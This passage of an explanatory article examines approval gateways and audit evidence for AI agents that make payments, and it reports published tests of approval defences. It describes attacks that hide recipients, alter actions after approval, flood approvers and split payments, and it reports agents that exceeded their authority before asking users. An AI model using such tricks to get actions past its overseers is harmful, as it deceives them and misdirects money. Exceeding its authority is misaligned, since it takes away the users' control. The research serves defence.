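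| Yes | Yes | Nothing | The payment is late, or the service lost or withheld it |
| Yes | Yes | Two payments to Northfield | The service or another route repeated it |
| Yes | Yes | One payment to the stranger | Someone changed the order after release |
| No | Yes | One payment | The gateway failed or an attacker controls it |
| No | No | One payment | Someone used a route around the gateway |

The bookkeeper should get the statement directly from the bank, on a device that the agent can't control. A statement that the agent downloads and summarises adds nothing to the agent's own report. It also helps to call Northfield, on a number from an old paper invoice, and ask whether the money arrived. If the bank is the dishonest executor, its statement is only the executor's own report, and Northfield's answer is better evidence.

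Reconciliation doesn't catch an order that was already wrong when it was signed. If a false screen led the bookkeeper to sign the stranger's order, the approval, the release and the statement will all name the stranger's account, so they will match. The error will be found only if somebody compares them with a reliable record of Northfield's details or Northfield complains.

Keeping logs in another trust domain protects the evidence from later changes. If the gateway sends each entry to a server that the gateway's administrator can't edit, the administrator can't quietly rewrite last month's releases. Some logs protect their entries with a secret key that the writer and the checker share, so anyone who can check an entry can also forge one. Schrock's draft therefore requires signatures that anyone can check with a public key.

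The operator of a signed log can still deceive people by keeping two versions and showing one to the auditor and the other to the firm. The draft recommends that outside witnesses sign the log's root after checking that the new version extends the one they saw before. The witnesses must belong to separate trust domains, so several programs run by one company don't qualify. Comparing signed roots can prove that two versions conflict, but not that either is complete. If the payment service's false confirmation goes into the log, the witnesses will help to preserve it.

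### Software independence

Voting researchers faced this problem with electronic voting machines, where a program records the votes, counts them and reports the result. If the program is faulty, a recount by the same program repeats the fault. In 2006, the cryptographer Ronald Rivest and John Wack of the US standards institute NIST proposed a requirement called software independence. A voting system is software-independent if an undetected change or error in its software can't cause an undetectable change or error in the election's outcome.

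Knowing what the executor did requires evidence that the software can't alter, so that a wrong result leaves a trace. It doesn't require perfect software or even a way to find the fault. The usual example is a paper ballot that the voter checks before it goes into the box. Officials can later count a random sample of the ballots by hand and compare it with the machine's total. The paper only makes a wrong result detectable, so it protects nobody if voters don't read it and officials never count it.

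For the invoice, this requirement would mean that any hidden fault in the payment service that sent the money elsewhere would leave a discrepancy the firm could find. The service's own confirmation fails this requirement, as the control-room screens at Natanz would have. A signed order and a statement obtained directly from the bank can together meet it, with the order corresponding to the ballot and the statement to the announced result.

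The comparison isn't exact, because a voter can read a paper ballot without software, while the bookkeeper needs a phone to read the order and the bank needs software to produce the statement. The firm's check therefore still relies on some software, though not the payment service's. This is still a considerable improvement, because a fraudster would have to corrupt the bank's records or the phone as well as the service.

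Rivest and Wack also defined a strong form, in which officials can correct the outcome without holding the election again. Paper ballots often allow this, since a full hand count can replace a wrong total. A payment to a stranger is harder to correct, because evidence of who should have received the money doesn't recover it.

### When nobody can undo the action

A firm that detects a wrong payment still has to recover it, and the stranger may have emptied the account by then. Wu and colleagues count an action as having happened even if someone later reverses it. Schrock's draft treats a remedy as a new action that needs its own authorisation, not as a way of undoing the old one. A refund may restore the firm's balance, but Northfield has still had to wait, and the firm may have missed other payments in the meantime. The bookkeeper's signed order, together with the bank's ledger, supports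 a claim against the payment service.

The longer a firm takes to detect a problem, the more it can also lose. If the payment service can send out up to £10,000 a day and the firm reconciles its accounts once a month, a dishonest service could take about £300,000 between checks. Daily reconciliation reduces this to about £10,000, plus whatever the service sends while the firm reacts. Some actions, such as deleting the only backup or handing over a cryptocurrency wallet, may cause the whole loss the first time they happen. Bybit's blockchain records were accurate and public, but the coins could not be recovered through those records.

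Physical damage can be even harder to trace. Langner thinks the early version of Stuxnet was meant to strain the centrifuges so they would break early, though not necessarily during the attack. An accurate pressure reading the next morning would have come too late to protect them, and a centrifuge failure weeks later might have looked like another fault of an unreliable design.

The bank can hold the order as pending while the gateway reads the account number and amount directly from the bank, then pay only after the gateway confirms that they match the order the bookkeeper approved. This uses the same comparison as a read-back after payment, but a mismatch stops the money from leaving. It works only if the bank offers such a hold and the payment service cannot confirm the order itself. Sending a small test payment before the full amount offers little protection, because a dishonest service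 can deliver the first £1 correctly and misdirect the rest.

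## How well do these defences perform in tests?

Kodathala and colleagues have published the fullest tests of approval defences so far. They attacked three designs by other groups, audited ten programs for running AI agents, and then tried to defeat their own gateway, ASU. They had an interest in ASU doing well, but they report several results that count against it. None of their approvers was human. Other researchers have tested people, mostly with discouraging results.

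### Twelve attacks on other people's designs

Each of the twelve attacks targets at least one of the seven properties that Kodathala and colleagues require of an approval. They tried the attacks on AP2, the approval design in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, and MCP elicitation, a feature that lets a tool server show the user a form and collect an answer. A dash in the table means the attack doesn't apply to that design.

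| Attack | Property it breaks | AP2 | Microsoft | MCP elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset a large amount with a negative one | Effect binding, scope integrity | Failed | Failed | – |
| Add a recipient in a minor field | Effect binding, trusted rendering | Failed | Failed | – |
| Stretch a standing permission | Scope integrity | Failed | – | – |
| Hide text with invisible characters | Trusted rendering | – | – | Worked |
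| Imitate the screen's own labels | Trusted rendering | – | Failed | Worked |
| Make two actions look the same | Trusted rendering | Partly worked | – | Worked |
| Register the agent's key as the user's | Agent independence | – | – | – |
| Exploit ambiguity in the signed data | Effect binding | – | Partly worked | – |
| Control the page that requests the signature | Agent independence, non-repudiation | – | – | – |
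| Change the action after approval | Effect binding | – | Failed | Partly worked |
| Flood the approver with requests | Flood resistance | – | Partly worked | – |
| Split a large action into small ones | Flood resistance, scope integrity | Partly worked | – | – |

Elicitation did worst because the software passes on the server's message unchanged. In one test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical requests, and both payments went through after the answer "accept". These tests covered only the form. Under the MCP specification, servers are supposed to use a separate web page for sensitive requests.

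Microsoft's was the strongest outside design. Ambiguity in its signed data only makes it refuse some valid approvals. It doesn't claim to limit the number of requests, and the testers opened 50 at once.

AP2 resisted every attempt to change what the user had signed. Its weak points were in its sample code and in the work it leaves to developers. For example, two payments that are each within a budget but together exceed it will both pass unless the developer keeps a running total.

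Two independent studies make AP2's results look less reassuring. In one, *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) modelled AP2 and three similar protocols. In 86 checks, they reproduced 46 known or calibration cases and found 40 undocumented inconsistencies. They conclude that a series of valid steps can still result in a payment or delivery that doesn't match what the user authorised. The 40 inconsistencies are spread across the four protocols and mostly concern omissions in the specifications, so a careful builder might avoid some of them.

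*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) assumes that AP2's cryptography works and examines what happens before anyone signs. It lists 48 threats and rates eight as high-risk in at least one of five ways of deploying AP2. No complete public deployment existed, so the researchers built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. False data from a shop or a tool can mislead the agent into preparing a bad order, which the user then signs with a valid signature. The forged Northfield invoice would work the same way.

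ASU stopped eleven of the twelve attacks. The twelfth requires a deceptive page on the gateway's own site, which an agent would first have to take over.

### The audit of agent runtimes

A runtime is the software that passes a model's tool calls to the tools and pauses for approval when a developer asks it to. Kodathala and colleagues ran test programs against nine runtimes and read the code of a tenth, OpenClaw. Two of the runtimes offer two approval mechanisms each and one offers none, so the results below are given by mechanism and cover only those the team could measure.

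| Test | Mechanisms measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone change the action after approval? | 8 | 3 prevented it, 1 prevented it in part, 4 allowed it |
| Can one approval run an action twice? | 7 | 2 prevented it, 5 allowed it after a return to an earlier saved state |
| Does anything limit the number of requests? | 7 | None had a limit |

Google's Agent Development Kit got the partial result because it rejected changed arguments sent in the normal way but not changes made directly in its stored session. In the five runtimes with a built-in pause, a single model turn created 20 pending approvals. The team also concluded from reading the programming interfaces that no runtime produces a signed approval record that an outsider could check.

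One result suggests that these flaws can persist after they are first reported. An earlier report showed that attackers could change approved actions in versions of the Agno runtime up to 3.0.9. Kodathala and colleagues found that the same attack still worked on version 3.1.3, the latest they tested.

The audit covers developer toolkits and leaves out Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, whose code is proprietary. It also tests each toolkit's basic approval step, which a careful developer can strengthen. It doesn't measure how well anyone can tamper with the approval from inside the agent's program. Instead, the team assumed that an agent controls everything in its own process.

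### What the proofs establish

The team used Tamarin to check whether ASU's rules hold across any number of simultaneous sessions when the agent can send any message. The proofs depend on up to three hypotheses: the approver bases the decision on the card's trusted fields (H1), only the genuine phone holder can register a user's first key (H2), and the approval page is honest (H3).

The main guarantees need different hypotheses:

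- One approval leads to at most one execution. This needs none of the three.
- If an action runs, the user's phone signed its digest. This needs H2.
- If an action runs, the user approved that action. This needs all three.

The difference between the last two matters in a dispute. In the attack Tamarin found on a version without H1, the agent describes a payment of 5 to Alice, but the order sends 500 to the attacker. The user believes the description and approves, and the phone signs the attacker's order. An auditor would then find a valid signature from the right key on the order that ran.

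The team also checked weakened versions of the protocol. Without the step that marks an approval as used, only the single-use guarantee failed. When a secret shared between the phone and the gateway replaced the passkey, only non-repudiation failed, because the gateway could then have produced the evidence itself. All 53 statements tested came out as expected, but the team wrote both the statements and the model. The proofs cover the protocol's rules, not the code that implements them, and they can't show whether a real bookkeeper satisfies H1.

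### Scripted attacks and simulated approvers

To measure how often attacks succeed, Kodathala and colleagues ran 27,108 trials with 28 scripted attack scenarios. They compared ASU with weaker designs, such as a one-time code, a card written by the agent, and an approval covering a whole session. Simulated approvers made the decisions. One compared the entire card with the user's task, another missed differences at rates the team chose, and others were careless, tired or inclined to believe the agent.

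In tests with the approver who sometimes missed differences, attacks that used substitution, replay or the stretching of standing permissions succeeded every time when an approval wasn't tied to an action. They never succeeded against ASU, as expected from its design, because an approval of one order can't release another.

The team then used AgentDojo, a public benchmark of office, travel, banking and chat tasks with planted malicious instructions. They made 609 pairs of user tasks and injected tasks, and replayed the tool calls from a script instead of running a live agent. The agent always claimed to be doing what the user had asked. The attacks succeeded 54% of the time with a card written by the agent and 3% of the time with ASU's card. The successful attacks against ASU's card were all actions that the firm's policy would have allowed without approval.

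The 3% assumes an approver who compares every detail with the task and never makes a mistake, and the team calls this an upper limit on human performance. For an approver who believes the agent's explanation whenever it is visible, ASU did no better than the agent's own card, at 54%. Removing the explanation cut this to 5%, which is a good reason to leave it out.

A scripted attacker is also easier to beat than a real one. Each scenario used one technique, while a determined attacker would try several and might look for weaknesses specific to ASU.

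### Language models as approvers

Some products already let a model approve an agent's actions, so Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 models from nine vendors in that role. One test used the email to the boss with a blind copy to an attacker. The agent's description left out the copy but was otherwise true, so it contained nothing to object to. All 15 models approved the email when they saw only this description, and one gave the reason "The action matches the user's request exactly". All 15 refused when they saw ASU's card, which listed both addresses in its title. The card did not make the models more likely to refuse actions in general.

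Across 23 attacks, the models caught 30% from the agent's description and 98% from the card. They caught none of the hidden recipients, false descriptions or padded commands from the description alone. With the card, their detection rate was lowest, at 88%, when the agent had openly substituted a plausible value, such as an account number with two digits swapped.

The card also made the models refuse 16% of harmless requests, which they had always approved from the description. In 88 of the 103 refusals, the stated reason was that the message body contained placeholder text, which the team had put there. Without those 88 refusals, the rate would have been about 2%. A firm's real messages wouldn't contain placeholders, but they would contain other details that look odd to a reviewer who doesn't know the business. The test included only 11 harmless requests, so neither figure is a good guide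 to how often this would happen.

In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company's classifier blocked 800 dangerous commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier had allowed. Because testers approved most of the dangerous commands, they added very little as a second check. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for the classifier alone.

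Anthropic was testing its own product, and some of its other evidence is weaker than it looks. In a prompt-injection test it commissioned, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models with the classifier on. But with the permission checks off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average against its latest models, so the classifier had almost nothing left to prevent. Apollo Research, an outside firm, used harder attacks. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

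### No measurable gain from the phone

One design in Kodathala and colleagues' trials showed the same trusted card on the agent's own computer, without a phone or a signature. Its results matched ASU's in 137 of 140 comparisons in the scripted trials and in every AgentDojo comparison. The three differences arose because ASU offered a standing permission and the on-screen version didn't. The offer helped the approver who sometimes missed details but harmed the careless one, because one careless click also approved later actions. Stretching attacks on the careless approver succeeded 70% of the time with the offer and 30% without it.

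The phone, the most inconvenient part of ASU, made no measurable difference, but the experiments could hardly have shown one. The attacker controlled the agent but never the computer's display, so a card on the laptop was as reliable as a card on the phone.

If the attacker also controlled the laptop, they could draw a false card for the stranger's order or press the button themselves. A card sent straight from the gateway to the phone should withstand both attacks, though nobody has measured this in a trial. The phone also provides a signature that an auditor can check later. A firm that runs its agent in a well-isolated environment and doesn't need that evidence might reasonably start with an on-screen card.

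### Flooding and tired approvers

ASU did poorly against flooding. When the gateway set no limits, an agent that kept sending bad requests always got one approved by the simulated approver who misses some details. With ASU's limits, the agent still succeeded between 45% and 60% of the time, depending on the policy.

A simple calculation shows why limits help so little. Suppose the bookkeeper misses a bad request one time in five, and the gateway locks the agent out after three refusals. The chance that at least one of the first three requests gets through is

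1 − 0.8³ = 49%

To bring this risk below 5%, the bookkeeper could miss at most one bad request in 59. Allowing only one attempt would reduce the risk to 20%, but then one mistaken refusal would lock out an honest agent.

Asking less often doesn't clearly solve the problem either. In a simulation where each prompt made the approver more careless, attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the gateway asked about everything and in 62% when it asked about nothing. The rate was 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees, but 25 of those 31 percentage points came from actions that went ahead without a prompt. The ranking of the policies changes with the assumed rate of fatigue, so a firm can't choose a policy from these figures alone.

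Accounts from working programmers support the assumption that people tire. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping checks when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt hadn't shown what the command would do to the files (some reports fall into both groups). People are more likely to report damage than a prompt that worked, so these figures don't measure how often review fails.

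Tired users also grant permissions that stay in force after the task ends. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) measures the share of actions that would need approval on a fresh installation but run without a prompt after several ordinary tasks. The share grew differently under the rules of four products, and Codex and OpenCode stayed more selective than the other two. An attacker who waits until a user has approved a few weeks of routine work may therefore trigger fewer prompts.

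Leaving the agent to decide when to ask is even worse. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) found 313 test runs in which an agent both exceeded its authority and consulted the user. In 214 of them (68%), the agent first consulted the user only after it had exceeded its authority. A gateway that holds the credentials avoids this problem because the gateway decides when approval is necessary.

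### People with accurate descriptions

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the closest test of whether people use an accurate description well. It had 113 participants in the United States, none of whom worked in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Every prompt described the action truthfully and in plain language.

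Participants who decided on each action separately approved 96 of the 238 excessive actions (40%). The rate falls to 32% without one harmless example, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of 34 people allowed. But 12 of the 34 let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 12 let it read private messages.

Yan expected that people might do better if they set rules in advance, so another group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. That group blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided case by case. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they decided little in advance, and they then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that came up.

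Yan registered the analysis before collecting the data, which makes selective reporting less likely. However, later recruits all joined the group with rules, so the assignment wasn't fully random. The excessive actions weren't attacks, and some participants may have welcomed the help, so 40% isn't an estimate of how often people would approve fraud.

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to actual deception. The 303 participants did realistic jobs, such as choosing the best candidate from a set of CVs, using an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed that something was wrong. Warnings worked better when they interrupted the task and were easy to check. The participants didn't have a trusted card, so the study measures how much protection people provide without one.

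### Harm built from acceptable steps

A card for one action can't show harm that comes from several steps combined. In the main example of *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into the file it then asks to send. The tool, recipient and file name are all correct.

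The paper's monitor keeps track of where each file came from. If the agent reads files z₁ to zₖ and writes a new file z′, the new file inherits all their origins:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

L(z) is the set of sources behind file z. The monitor assumes the agent copied everything it read, though it may have copied only part. Before a consequential action, the monitor compares the combined effect with the user's instructions and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if its record is incomplete, "unknown".

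The study tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's instructions and a log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
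| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

ASU's card is most like the second screen, with which people approved 43% of the unsafe requests. Most of the improvement came from adding the instructions and the history. Organising those facts around the consequence lowered unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 points after statistical adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. Organising them this way may therefore have made no difference to safety beyond what the log provided. It also didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of steps, as people approved seven of 30 such requests with either screen.

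Violations would be much rarer in a real office than in this study. If one request in 100 were unsafe and people refused at the same rates as in the study, those using the last screen would refuse about 18 legitimate requests for every unsafe one they refused. Those rates probably wouldn't hold, because people who almost never see a violation tend to stop looking for one.

The monitor can also block actions without asking anybody, and this worked better than the screens. In tests with two small open models, agents under attack carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of 120 runs. When the monitor blocked every action labelled "violation" or "unknown", this fell to 6 and 7. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs.

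Much of this performance depends on the monitor having a complete record. When the researchers withheld part of the record, the monitor detected 64% of the violations that built up over several steps, down from 86%. Blocking the unclear cases reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to 77%. A firm whose agent uses outside services would often have such gaps, because it can't record what those services do with a file. The researchers suggest sending the unclear cases to a person with a note of what is missing, but they haven't tested whether people would judge them any better.
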